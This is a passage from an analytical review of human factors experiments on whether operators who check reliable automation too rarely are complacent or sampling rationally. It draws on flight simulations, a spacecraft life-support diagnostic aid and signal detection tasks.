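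The optimal-control figure is zero because the pilot isn't steering the altitude, which makes *g* zero. (This assumes that the altitude tells the pilot nothing useful about the speed.) Zero would be absurd advice for someone who is supposed to catch an autopilot failure, but Baron and Kleinman's example contained no automation that could fail. They also described a version for people who only monitor, in which the operator's instructions determine how much each error matters. In that version, an operator told to watch the altitude would look at the altimeter some of the time.

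Carbonell's model and the expected-value model disagree for a different reason. Both treat altitude as the most important reading, but in Carbonell's model the risk can grow even while the needle is still, because a drift may have started since the pilot's last look. Our expected-value calculation used only the needle's past movement, which doesn't reflect the chance that the autopilot will stop holding altitude.

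A researcher could allow for that chance by raising the altimeter's expectancy. An increase from 0.01 to 0.03 would raise the product for altitude from 1 to 3 and its share of looks to 3/7.5, or 40%. That is 24 looks a minute, the same as in Carbonell's model, so the pilot would count as complacent under both models. Whether the pilot counts as complacent therefore depends on how likely the researcher thinks a failure is, even in a model with no separate term for failures.

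## Are missed automation failures the result of rational sampling?

People tend to check reliable automation less often, so they miss more of its failures. They may have noticed how rarely it fails and reduced their checking to match, accepting a few misses in return for time to do other work. Moray and Inagaki's argument allows for this but doesn't establish that the people in any particular experiment were behaving so sensibly.

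Suppose an airline fits a better autopilot, and the optimal rate for its pilots falls from 20 looks a minute to 15. A pilot who cuts back to 15 has adjusted correctly, but one who cuts back to five has gone much too far and is complacent. An experimenter who finds only that people look less often at reliable automation can't tell these two pilots apart.

Beliefs about reliability can be wrong in the same way. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined whether people's estimates rise when reliability rises (sensitivity) and whether they match the true figure (calibration). Someone who estimates that an 80% reliable machine is 90% reliable, and that a 90% reliable machine is 99.9% reliable, is sensitive but badly calibrated, and will probably check both machines too rarely.

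If missed failures result from rational sampling, people should estimate the automation's failure rate reasonably from their experience and check it about as often as that estimate justifies. They should also gain something from checking less often, such as steadier steering. When a miss would have worse consequences, they should check more often, even if the automation fails no more often than before.

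### An optimal rate for the flight simulation

Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking experiment had shown that participants with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often than other participants did. To find out whether that was too rarely, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated an optimal rate for the same simulation, with its gauges, tracking task and fuel tanks. They did so in five steps:

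1. They assumed that each look lasts one second, so a participant has at most 60 looks a minute to share among the three windows. (Moray had put the minimum for experienced operators at half a second, but these participants were new to the simulation.)
2. They gave each task a cost between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it was the share of automation failures missed. For tracking, it was the share of time the target spent outside its box, and for fuel, the share of time the tanks were outside their limits.
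3. In a pilot study, they had people look at one window at a time, at a pace set by a metronome, and measured the cost at three sampling rates for each task.
4. They fitted a smooth curve to each set of results. The curves were nearly flat at both ends, since a few looks achieve very little and someone who already looks often gains little from looking more.
5. They added the three costs together and found the sampling rates that made the total as low as possible.

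The calculation gave almost the same answer whether the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%.

| Window | Optimal looks per minute | Time between looks |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 14 | 4.3 seconds |
| Tracking | 39 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fuel | 7 | 8.5 seconds |

Each malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a perfect observer could have caught them all by looking once every ten seconds. The optimal rate is more than twice that, probably because one second is not always long enough to notice that a fluctuating pointer has shifted, and because participants also had to press a key before the malfunction cleared.

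Bagheri and Jamieson intended these rates as a reference for comparing people's strategies and did not expect anybody to achieve them. Participants had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard, and the calculation did not allow time for that.

### Why reliability made no difference

An optimal monitor should look just as often at automation that misses two malfunctions in ten minutes as at automation that misses seven, partly because the response window is the same for both. A look every 20 seconds catches half of all ten-second failures, however many there are, so the same curve relates looking to the detection rate at both levels of reliability. If failures of the more reliable automation had stayed visible for 30 seconds, participants could have caught the same share of them with fewer looks.

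But the optimal sampling rate can change even when the window is fixed. When we gave each missed failure a fixed penalty, the gauges had the same ten-second window, yet the best policy could switch from looking every ten seconds to never looking as the automation improved.

The difference is that Bagheri and Jamieson defined the cost as the *share* of failures missed, not the number. Missing one failure adds 50 percentage points to the cost when the automation is reliable and fails twice, but about 14 when it is unreliable and fails seven times. A single miss therefore counts 3.5 times as much with reliable automation, which exactly cancels out the effect of having 3.5 times fewer failures to miss.

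Participants were told that the three tasks were equally important. They might well have taken this to mean that missing every failure was as bad as never keeping the target in its box, however many failures there were. That interpretation is reasonable for the experiment but less so for a real aircraft, where an engine fire does the same damage whether it is the only one this year or one of seven.

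We could instead fix the penalty for each miss at one seventh, as for the unreliable automation. Missing both failures of the reliable automation would then carry a penalty of 2/7, or about 0.29, instead of 1. The optimal monitor would have less reason to look at the gauges, but may still look at them almost as often. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that a participant who followed the optimal strategy could do nearly perfectly on all three tasks. Suppose the tracking and fuel penalties under that strategy added up to 0.05. Ignoring the gauges completely could then reduce those penalties by at most 0.05, but would add 0.29 for the missed failures.

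This is a serious problem for the claim that the participants sampled rationally. If they had enough time to do everything well, those who missed most of the failures gave up a lot for very little. A defender could reply that looking is tiring, or that participants had less time than the calculation suggests. The pilot study measured each task separately, so nobody had to track a target, manage the fuel and watch the gauges at the calculated rates all at once.

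Bagheri and Jamieson concluded from the spare time that someone who looked at the gauges at the optimal rate would have caught almost all the malfunctions without automation, so they questioned whether the task needed automating at all. They also suggested that less reliable automation might work better, because operators would find something wrong more often and so have more reason to keep looking.

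That would require a large improvement in detection. If there are two failures, an operator who catches a third of them misses about 1.3 on average. If there are seven, the operator would have to catch 81% of them to miss no more than that, and would have five more failures to correct by hand.

### Did the participants look too rarely?

Bagheri and Jamieson then used their curves to calculate the cost of each participant's actual sampling rates. Participants with constantly reliable automation had a significantly more costly strategy than those in any other condition, because they looked at the gauges less often than was optimal. Participants whose automation varied in reliability monitored the gauges at rates that did not differ significantly from the optimum. In Moray's terms, the constant-high group was complacent and the variable groups were roughly eutactic.

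The constant-high group showed little sign of gaining anything in return. Their costs for tracking and fuel, and their performance on those tasks, did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. With only six participants in each condition, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, but that benefit would have had to make up for a much higher cost on the gauges.

In every condition, however, participants also looked at the tracking window less than was optimal and at the fuel window more than was optimal. The tracking task had no automation to trust, since participants controlled the target with a joystick. People can therefore sample below a calculated optimal rate for reasons other than excessive trust in a machine.

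The calculated rate could also be wrong. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that people look at each window at regular intervals, but a sensible person checks the fuel more often when a tank is nearly empty. Someone who has just switched on a pump also needs to look again soon to check that it is working. The calculation left out both of these reasons, so some of the apparently excessive looks may have been useful.

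Bagheri and Jamieson still declined to call the constant-high group complacent, because its monitoring became more efficient after the third block and was comparable to that of the other groups by the eighth. But a group that improves in this way could still be complacent by Moray's definition.

This trend is also hard to reconcile with the rational explanation. Someone who is gradually learning that a machine is reliable should look often at first and then cut back, but these participants started looking more after half an hour, when they had more evidence of reliability than before. Their ratings of their own ability suggest a possible reason. The constant-high group was the least confident that it could detect failures, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These participants knew that the automation was imperfect but rarely caught it failing, so they may have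 suspected that they were missing something and decided to look more carefully. That would be a rational response, and it does not fit the self-satisfaction described in early definitions of complacency.

We should not make too much of the trend. In the gaze data in Vincenzi's volume, the change in time between looks over the session did not differ significantly between conditions. Participants in every condition also tended to develop a more efficient strategy, so some of the constant-high group's improvement could be due to practice. The experiment lasted only two hours, and a pilot who has flown with the same autopilot for ten years might behave quite differently.

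### Misses that the average rate does not explain

Even once the constant-high group was sampling as often as the other groups, its detection rate stayed significantly lower. If the average sampling rate fully explained detection, the group's detection rate should have caught up too.

The timing of the looks may partly explain the missed failures. Suppose two participants each look at the gauges every five seconds on average. One looks exactly every five seconds and catches every ten-second failure. The other repeatedly makes five looks one second apart and then ignores the gauges for 21 seconds. Any failure that begins in the first 11 seconds of that gap ends before the next look, so this participant misses 44% of failures. Bagheri and Jamieson's calculation used only the average rate, so it would give the same result for both participants.

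In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues make the related criticism that summary measures, such as the percentage of time a person spends looking at each area, don't capture how attention moves between areas. They used a newer version of the same simulation and analysed gaze transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable those movements are. This describes the order of the looks, but to find out whether long gaps between them caused the misses, researchers would need to check the time between the participant's last look and the start of each failure.

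Participants may also have looked at a gauge during a failure without noticing that its pointer had moved. Neither explanation supports the idea that they had worked out a suitable sampling rate and missed only the failures that fell between well-timed looks.

### Controllers who missed a conflict

The participants in these experiments had learned the simulation in a few minutes, so their choices may not be typical of professionals. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers who used an automated aid to detect conflicts between aircraft. They simulated a future system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less often with the automation than without it.

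This links misses to looking more directly than the 1993 experiment did, and it shows that reduced looking is not confined to beginners.

However, it doesn't show that the controllers looked too rarely. With the aid, a controller has to find only the conflicts the aid misses instead of every conflict on the radar, so the optimal rate is probably lower. Suppose a controller looks at part of the radar 30 times a minute without the aid, and the optimal rate with the aid is 20. If the controller looks 22 times a minute with the aid, that is much less often than before but still more than necessary.

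A eutactic controller can also miss a conflict by bad luck, so either complacent or eutactic controllers could have produced Metzger and Parasuraman's result.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for missed conflicts if they stayed visible for a minute or more, as they did on Thackray and Touchstone's radar screen. But to calculate an optimal sampling rate, we would still need to know how often the aid fails, how long each conflict remains correctable, and what else the controller has to do.

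### Why does variable reliability help?

The hardest result for a rational account to explain is that people detect more failures when the automation's reliability keeps changing. Bagheri and Jamieson made the comparison more precise by selecting blocks in which everyone had the same number of failures to catch. When reliability was high, each participant had two failures to catch, and the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of them than the group whose automation had been reliable throughout. When reliability was low, the difference was not significant, although the constant-reliability group did worse in 11 of the 12 blocks.

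People with equally reliable automation therefore monitored it differently depending on its history. They had to estimate the current failure rate, though the difference would have been irrational if they had known it. Participants with variable automation had faced an average of 4.5 failures per block, more than twice as many as the constant-high group. So they had good reason to expect more failures, even during a block when the automation was working well.

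A changing failure rate also makes old experience less useful. If a machine has been equally reliable for months, the operator learns almost nothing new about its reliability by checking it again. If its reliability changes every ten minutes, a check may help the operator find out whether it has got worse, as well as catch any failure in progress. A rational operator might therefore check a machine more often when its reliability keeps changing.

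Participants whose automation was always unreliable provide a test of these explanations. They faced seven failures in every block, so if people looked more because they expected more failures, this group should have looked the most. It did badly in the 1993 study but about as well as the variable groups in the replication. The replication fits the idea that people respond to the average failure rate, but the 1993 result doesn't.

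If the constant-low group behaved rationally, the value of keeping track of change doesn't explain the 1993 result, even though that group's constantly unreliable automation had no changes to track. Information is valuable only if it might affect what someone does. The group's behaviour would imply that seven failures in ten minutes are too few to make frequent looks worthwhile. Someone whose automation switches between two failures and seven would then have no reason to keep track, because frequent looks wouldn't be worthwhile in either state.

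Rational sampling could still explain the missed failures, because the participants didn't know that reliability would never fall below 56.25%. Someone who has seen a machine go from two failures in one block to seven in another may reasonably worry that it will fail 14 times in the next, while someone who has seen exactly seven in every block has less reason to worry. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment measured whether participants had such worries.

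A complacency account explains the 1993 result more simply. If constant reliability leads people to form a fixed attitude towards the automation, as Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment implies, then the level of reliability might not matter much, and any change in it would disrupt the habit and make people look again. But then the constant-low group in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment should also have done badly.

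Bagheri and Jamieson considered whether 56.25% reliability was too low for anyone to become complacent. This could explain their result, but not why the same level had seemed to produce complacency in 1993. Each explanation fits one of the two experiments better than the other. The replication had only six people in its constant-low group, so repeating it with many more participants would be more useful than another interpretation of the existing results.

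### Learning without calculating

People may adjust how they monitor automation without calculating an optimal rate or becoming self-satisfied. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) modelled this on a computer with a connectionist network, which consists of simple units joined by links. Experience strengthens some links and weakens others, which changes the network's behaviour. The network can learn to respond less often without representing the probability of a failure or the consequences of missing one.

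A much simpler learning rule than the one in their network illustrates how this could happen. Suppose an operator's tendency to look at a gauge is a number between 0 and 1. Each time a look reveals a failure, the number moves 5% of the way towards 1. Each time a look finds nothing wrong, it moves 1% of the way towards 0. If one look in nine reveals a failure, the tendency settles at about 0.38. If only one look in 30 does, it settles at about 0.15. The operator ends up looking less at the more reliable automation, but how often they look doesn't depend on whether a missed failure would mean a crooked label or a crashed aircraft.

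Bagheri and Jamieson suggested something similar about their own participants. They cited Jerison and Wing (1963), who argued that detecting a signal rewards a person for looking and so controls how often they look. Participants with reliable automation had to look as often as those with less reliable automation to catch the same share of failures, but they looked and found no failure much more often.

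The simple rule doesn't explain variable reliability, though. An operator whose automation alternated between the two levels would settle somewhere between 0.15 and 0.38, whereas the variable group in 1993 caught far more failures than either constant group. Farrell and Lewandowsky's model does reproduce the benefit of variable reliability, so more complicated learning must be involved. The model also reproduces three other findings:

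- People detect fewer failures when automation takes over a task.
- The complexity of the task affects how well they monitor.
- They monitor better if the automation occasionally hands the task back to them.

A rational account can easily explain why complexity matters, because checking the automation interferes more with other tasks when there are more of them. It is harder to explain why monitoring would improve after the operator briefly takes over the task. Suppose a pilot flies by hand for ten minutes and then switches the same autopilot back on. The autopilot is exactly as reliable as before, so a pilot who had been checking it at the optimal rate should return to that rate. If the pilot checks more often than before and catches more failures without doing worse at anything else, the earlier rate was probably too low.

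The rational account could still hold if the pilot learned something in the ten minutes. Practice might reduce the time and effort needed to read the instruments. The pilot might also discover how often the aircraft drifts off course, and realise that the autopilot was more important than it had seemed.

Reproducing these findings doesn't establish that people learn the way the network does. Farrell and Lewandowsky built the model knowing the experimental results, and a different model might reproduce them too. It also doesn't prove that people sample badly, since a cook who never calculates anything can learn from years of burnt and unburnt stews to check the pot at the right intervals. Learning is most likely to go wrong when the important failures are too rare to learn from, or when people don't find out about the ones they miss, as in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment.

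*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) tests several cognitive models of this learning process, which it describes as currently unclear. People revise their judgements of reliability as they gain experience, but they often lag behind changes in the automation. A monitor could therefore sample at a rate that suited the automation's earlier reliability but no longer does.

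### Experiments that could separate the explanations

All three explanations predict that people will look less at very reliable automation, so more experiments showing this won't help us choose between them. It would be more useful to change the optimal sampling rate without changing what people have experienced, or the other way round. The table shows what we would expect in three such experiments.

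| Change | Rational sampling | Fixed attitude | Learning from what looks reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter announces a much larger fine for each missed failure | People look more straight away | Little change | Little change until people start paying fines |
| The experimenter warns that reliability may fall at any time | People look more straight away | Little change | Little change unless failures become more common |
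| People do the task by hand for ten minutes, then get the same automation back | They return to their earlier rate | They look more for a while | They look more for a while |

Announcing a larger fine would be the cleanest test, because it would raise the optimal sampling rate without changing the failure rate, the response window or the participants' experience. It would work only if the original fine was small enough to leave people some reason to look less often. The experimenters would also need to measure tracking and fuel management, since people who look at the gauges more should do worse on these tasks unless they already had time to spare.

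A warning is harder to interpret, because it might make people check the gauges more often simply by reminding them that the gauges exist. Experimenters could control for this by giving another group an equally prominent reminder that reliability will stay the same. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, took a step toward such a test by studying automation whose reliability depended on the context. A rational monitor who knows when a machine is likely to fail should concentrate checks at those times, even before missing a failure.

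The optimal rate itself is also worth testing. Experimenters could teach participants to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking window every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds while doing all three tasks together. If these participants caught nearly every failure and did as well as before on everything else, then those who had looked less often could have caught more failures without doing worse on the other tasks. If their tracking got much worse, the calculation had underestimated how much each look disrupts the other tasks, and some of the participants who seemed complacent by that standard may have been sampling sensibly.

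## Have people been shown to check less than a benchmark requires?

Bagheri and Jamieson needed a pilot study and several debatable assumptions to calculate an optimal sampling rate for their flight simulation. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology met Moray's demand for a standard without calculating a rate. They chose a task in which an automated aid makes a recommendation and the operator can look up whether it is right. This let them use a verification benchmark, the set of information a person must check to establish whether an automated recommendation is right.

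### A life-support system with a diagnostic aid

Participants supervised a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on and the aid displayed a diagnosis. Participants could accept it by sending the matching repair order, and the repair took 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was wrong, the alarm stayed red, and they had to keep controlling the system by hand until they found and repaired the real fault. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click a symbol that appeared at random times.

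Participants had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see the readings that could confirm or refute a diagnosis, and each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer logged which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. The experimenters worked out which readings were relevant to each diagnosis and scored participants by the share of those they opened. A score of 1 meant a complete check, and anything lower counted as some degree of complacency.

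Because the score can't go above 1, it can't identify the monitors whom Moray called sceptical. Someone who opened every relevant reading three times, and a dozen irrelevant ones, would still score 1.

### How much did participants check?

The group published its first full experiment, with 24 participants, in 2008. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the experimenters only warned the others that this could happen. Those who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. In the test itself, the aid worked correctly for some time and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Five participants (21%) followed it, which researchers call a commission error. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the people who made this error generally tended to accept diagnoses without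 checking them properly.

In a second experiment, the aid failed in a different way during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, but every diagnosis it gave was right. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check. In the 100-minute test after training, the aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

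Over the first nine faults, participants opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average. Later, 17 of 23 participants (74%) followed the wrong diagnosis, not counting one student whom the experimenters excluded for not following the procedure. Those who caught the error had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

Seeing missed alarms in training did not make people check diagnoses any more thoroughly, but it did make them more watchful when no alarm was on. They opened about 19 readings a minute during these quiet periods, compared with 14 for the other group. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. (Without a benchmark for the quiet periods, these figures don't show whether either group was complacent.)

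Participants therefore seem to have become more wary only of the function they had seen fail. Conversely, in the first experiment, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more but did not look at more readings between alarms. A sensible learner might well behave this way, because a faulty alarm is not necessarily evidence of faulty diagnoses.

### Useful readings and necessary ones

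Manzey and colleagues later made the benchmark stricter. In an experiment with 56 engineering students, they distinguished readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis from the smaller set needed to settle it. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. For the hardest, participants had to open two readings and intervene twice in the system to see how it responded.

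Forty-two of the students worked with an aid for three 40-minute blocks. Over time, they opened fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues called this "optimization of information sampling", because participants saved effort without making their checks less conclusive. If the benchmark had been all the useful readings, they would have seemed to grow more complacent.

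Suppose five readings are useful for checking a diagnosis, but three of them are enough to settle it. Someone who opens only those three scores 60% if the benchmark is all the useful readings, and 100% if it is only the ones needed to settle the diagnosis. In the second experiment, participants opened an average of 60% of the "relevant" readings, so they may not have needed some of the ones they skipped. But about four in five of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to expose it.

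People also skipped more of the necessary steps when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of them for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the intermediate ones and 91.1% for the hardest. The decline for the hardest faults occurred mainly among students with the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis. Most of these students opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions.

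The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the third block in which students used it, and 18 of the 42 students followed that diagnosis. Only seven of the 18 had left out part of the necessary check, while the other 11 had completed it and still made the error. Insufficient checking, as the stricter benchmark defines it, can therefore account for the error in only one in six students.

### Does checking decline with experience?

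In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested an explanation of how these errors develop. Each time the aid is right, people trust it a little more and may check it a little less. If nothing bad happens, they have reason to check even less next time. This process, sometimes called learned carelessness, could continue until they hardly check at all. Seeing the aid fail should have the opposite, stronger effect.

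The 88 participants had the most automated aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a final wrong one. The results for the final diagnosis were as follows.

| Earlier experience of the aid | Followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 5 correct | 0 of 22 |
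| 1 wrong, then 20 correct | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail once early on reduced the errors from 20% to about 5%. In the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, people who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for people who had not seen it. Trust gradually recovered as the aid kept working correctly, but people who had seen it fail did not start checking less.

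We can compare this with how someone might estimate the aid's reliability from experience alone. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for a person who starts with no idea how reliable something is, puts the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong at:

(wrong diagnoses so far + 1)/(all diagnoses so far + 2)

After five correct diagnoses, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. After 20, it is 1/22, or about 4.5%. After one wrong diagnosis and 20 correct ones, it is 2/23, or about 8.7%. (The participants would probably have made lower estimates, because the experimenters had told them that the aid was highly reliable and it had worked correctly in practice.)

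A single early failure should therefore still make someone more careful 20 diagnoses later, as it did in the experiment. But people should also check less as correct diagnoses accumulate, and participants' checking of the necessary readings did not decline significantly over the four half-hour blocks. This is a problem both for learned carelessness and for the idea that people closely adjust their checking to the evidence. The participants may have kept checking because the experimenters had told them to, or two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop.

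### Could checking less have been rational?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the experiments on diagnostic aids ruled out a rational strategy as the explanation for insufficient checking, since participants had fallen short of a normative standard. This would answer Moray's argument that missed failures alone don't show complacency. However, the verification benchmark is only what people must check to be certain of a diagnosis. It ignores the time and effort checking takes and the chance that the aid is wrong. The benchmark for diagnosing a leaking valve is the same whether the aid is wrong half the time or once in a million, so meeting it may take more effort than certainty is worth.

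Suppose a complete check costs *c*, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is *p*, and following a wrong diagnosis costs *L* more than catching it. If a complete check always exposes a wrong diagnosis, it is worthwhile only when:

*pL* > *c*

We can apply this to the second experiment by measuring both checking and losses in seconds. Suppose it takes four seconds to open and read each item and a diagnosis requires three items, so a complete check takes 12 seconds. A participant who follows a wrong diagnosis loses 60 seconds to a useless repair. Participants have to find the real fault by hand whether or not they catch the error, so *L* is 60 seconds. One of the aid's 12 diagnoses was wrong, so *pL* is five seconds. Checking every diagnosis would take 144 seconds and save 60, so by this measure participants should not have checked at all.

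Suppose the same aid were used with a real crew. A useless repair might leave them short of oxygen for another minute, and the people running the mission might be willing to spend an hour of an operator's time to prevent that. With *L* at 3,600 seconds, *pL* is 300 seconds, which is 25 times as long as a check takes. The operator should therefore check every diagnosis unless the aid was wrong less than once in 300 diagnoses. An operator who opened 60% of the readings would then be complacent judged by the consequences of errors as well as by the benchmark.

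The students knew that they were in a laboratory and received a flat €40 for completing the study, so a wrong diagnosis cost them no money. They may have wanted to do well anyway, but we don't know how many seconds of checking that was worth to them. In the experiment with 56 students, a person who accepted every diagnosis would have got 18 of the 19 faults right, or 95%, which is higher than the average of about 91% for students who worked without an aid. However, 13 of the 14 students without an aid correctly identified the fault that the aid got wrong.

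A partial check can also be the best policy. Suppose the first of three readings exposes 60% of wrong diagnoses, the first two expose 85%, and all three expose 100%. Each reading takes four seconds, one diagnosis in 12 is wrong, and following a wrong one wastes two minutes. Opening the first reading saves six seconds on average, which is more than the four it takes. The second saves only another 2.5 seconds and the third 1.5, so neither is worth opening. The best policy is to open one reading out of three, which would give a score of 33% and let 40% of wrong diagnoses through.

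The differences between participants are harder to explain in this way. All had the same aid and readings, yet those who missed the wrong diagnosis had opened about half of the relevant readings, while those who caught it had opened nearly nine tenths. Both groups could have been behaving optimally only if they differed in how much effort checking took, how reliable they thought the aid was, or how much they cared about being right. It would help to know whether people who checked less did better at their other tasks.

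The experiment with 56 students gives weak evidence of such a benefit. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with 28 seconds for those with the other aids. They also improved sooner at remembering to record the carbon dioxide level. But their aid also carried out the repair for them, which would have left them with more time and less to remember, however much they checked.

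### Does an instruction settle what is optimal?

Reichenbach and colleagues warned participants "to always cross-check" a diagnosis before confirming it, and the other experiments included similar warnings. A defender of the complacency account can therefore reply that the experimenters had already decided that checking was worth the effort, and that participants only had to follow the instruction, which many did not do.

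This reply has some merit because an instruction can set the goal. If the goal is to verify every diagnosis, the verification benchmark is the optimal amount of checking and anything less is a failure. An instruction can also be evidence of how likely or serious mistakes are. If a hospital requires a new pharmacist to check every prescription that a machine fills, the pharmacist should suspect that the machine makes mistakes, or that its mistakes are serious, even if the first 500 prescriptions are all correct, because the hospital has seen many more prescriptions than the pharmacist has.

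But an instruction isn't always worth following. Suppose the hospital's machine makes one mistake in 100,000 prescriptions, each check takes a minute, and the pharmacist could spend that minute advising patients about dangerous combinations of drugs. Checking every prescription would take more than 1,600 hours for each mistake caught. The hospital might still insist on it, perhaps to protect itself from lawsuits. A pharmacist who skipped the checks would break a rule but might do more good for patients.

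In the simulation, checking also competed with the other tasks for participants' time. In the experiment with 56 students, a carbon dioxide entry counted as on time only if it was made within five seconds of the full minute. If an alarm came on just before then, a participant who finished a 12-second check first would make the entry late. A warning to check diagnoses doesn't specify how many late entries are as bad as one wrong diagnosis.

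It also matters why people disobeyed. Participants get the same score whether they decide that the fourth reading isn't worth opening, which may be a good or a bad choice, or mean to open it but forget because the aid has always been right and their attention lapses. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of carefully weighing other information. That might be because people can't control their attention well enough, or because they don't think the instruction is worth the effort.

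The experiments therefore show that people often check less than certainty requires and less than the experimenters asked, but not that they check less than is worthwhile. Experimenters could test whether they do by fining participants for late entries and wrong diagnoses, then using the fines to calculate the best amount of checking.

### People who use a good aid too little

Other researchers have compared people's decisions with a statistical optimum and found an error in the opposite direction. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether an image of blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was difficult because the dominant colour made up only about 52% of the dots. On some trials, an aid gave an answer before the image appeared. The experimenters told participants that the aid was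 right 93% of the time, and participants learned after each trial whether their own answer was right.

Unlike the readings in the life-support system, the images did not let participants verify the aid's answer, because someone who studied an image carefully could still be wrong. The best policy was for participants to combine the aid's evidence with their own and give more weight to whichever was better.

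Psychologists measure how well someone can distinguish two possibilities by *d*′, the distance between the average evidence for each, in standard deviations. Participants had a *d*′ of about 2 by themselves, and the aid had a *d*′ of 3. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination has a *d*′ of:

√(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6

In the first experiment, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants would have needed that number to reach this optimum. The values of *d*′ and the participants' error rates let us estimate how often each approach gave the right answer.

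| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants without the aid | 84% |
| Participants with the aid | 90% |
| The aid by itself | 93% |
| Best combination, using only the aid's choice of colour | 95% |
| Best combination, using its strength ratings too | 96% |

The aid helped participants, but they would have done even better by copying its answer every time. Two further experiments had similar results. In one, the aid gave no strength ratings, and people did just as well, so people had probably made little use of the ratings when they were available. In the other, participants gained five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one, but this made no clear difference.

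When the aid chose orange, the odds that it was right were 93 to 7, or about 13 to one. Participants should have overruled it only if the image seemed at least 13 times as likely to be blue as orange. They overruled it when the image seemed only about three times as likely to be blue, which would have been sensible if the aid had been right about three quarters of the time. Bartlett and McCarley thought the most plausible explanation was that participants shifted their judgement towards the aid's answer, but not far enough. A model in which people deferred to the aid on only some trials fitted the results almost as well.

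This behaviour is hard to defend as a way of saving effort. A participant in the life-support simulation who skipped a reading at least saved a few seconds, but someone who overruled the aid on weak evidence did more work than necessary and got a worse result. People might have ignored the strength ratings to save effort, as Bartlett and McCarley suggested, but that doesn't explain why they didn't just accept the aid's choice of colour.

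*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found that people still used the aid poorly when it displayed its confidence in other ways, including likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. People came closer to the optimum with less reliable aids, but only because the best strategy with a very poor aid is to ignore it.

These experiments measured how much weight people gave to the aid's answer, not how often they looked, because the image appeared on every trial whether they wanted it or not. They show that people don't always rely too much on reliable automation, even when they know how reliable it is, but they don't show that the same people would check a diagnostic aid too often.

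The difference may be partly because participants in the dot experiments saw the aid fail repeatedly. It gave about seven wrong answers in every 100 aided trials, and the feedback revealed each one. Most people who followed a wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulation had never seen the aid give one. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment with 88 participants, a single early failure made people check more for the rest of the session. Someone who has seen dozens of failures may continue to doubt the aid even when its answer is better than their own.

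## Can someone look often enough and still miss the failure?

A log of opened readings, like an eye tracker's record, shows that people had the information in front of them but not that they took it in. A security guard could glance at a screen every ten seconds while thinking about something else and not notice a man climbing the fence. If ten seconds is the optimal interval, the guard would still count as eutactic under Moray's comparison.

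Researchers who regard complacency as a real failure of attention can therefore accept Moray's argument about sampling and still think that something went wrong. On their account, a person could look just as often and still miss failures, either by attending too little during each look or by attending less well as a long watch goes on.

### Looking without seeing

In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss malfunctions only because their eyes are elsewhere. They laid the automated gauges over the tracking task, so anyone who followed the target also had the gauges in view. Participants were still worse at detecting malfunctions under automation. If gaze direction were the whole explanation, the overlay should have removed the difference.

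This is a bigger problem for eye tracking than for the rational account, though. People can attend to one of two overlapping things and ignore the other, as drivers do when they watch the road through a dirty windscreen. The participants may have sampled the target and the gauges at a sensible rate by switching their attention without moving their eyes, which an eye tracker could not have recorded.

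Manzey's group found more direct evidence in the experiment with 56 students. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had met the verification benchmark. The group also compared how long people spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right, which suggests they hadn't noticed anything odd.

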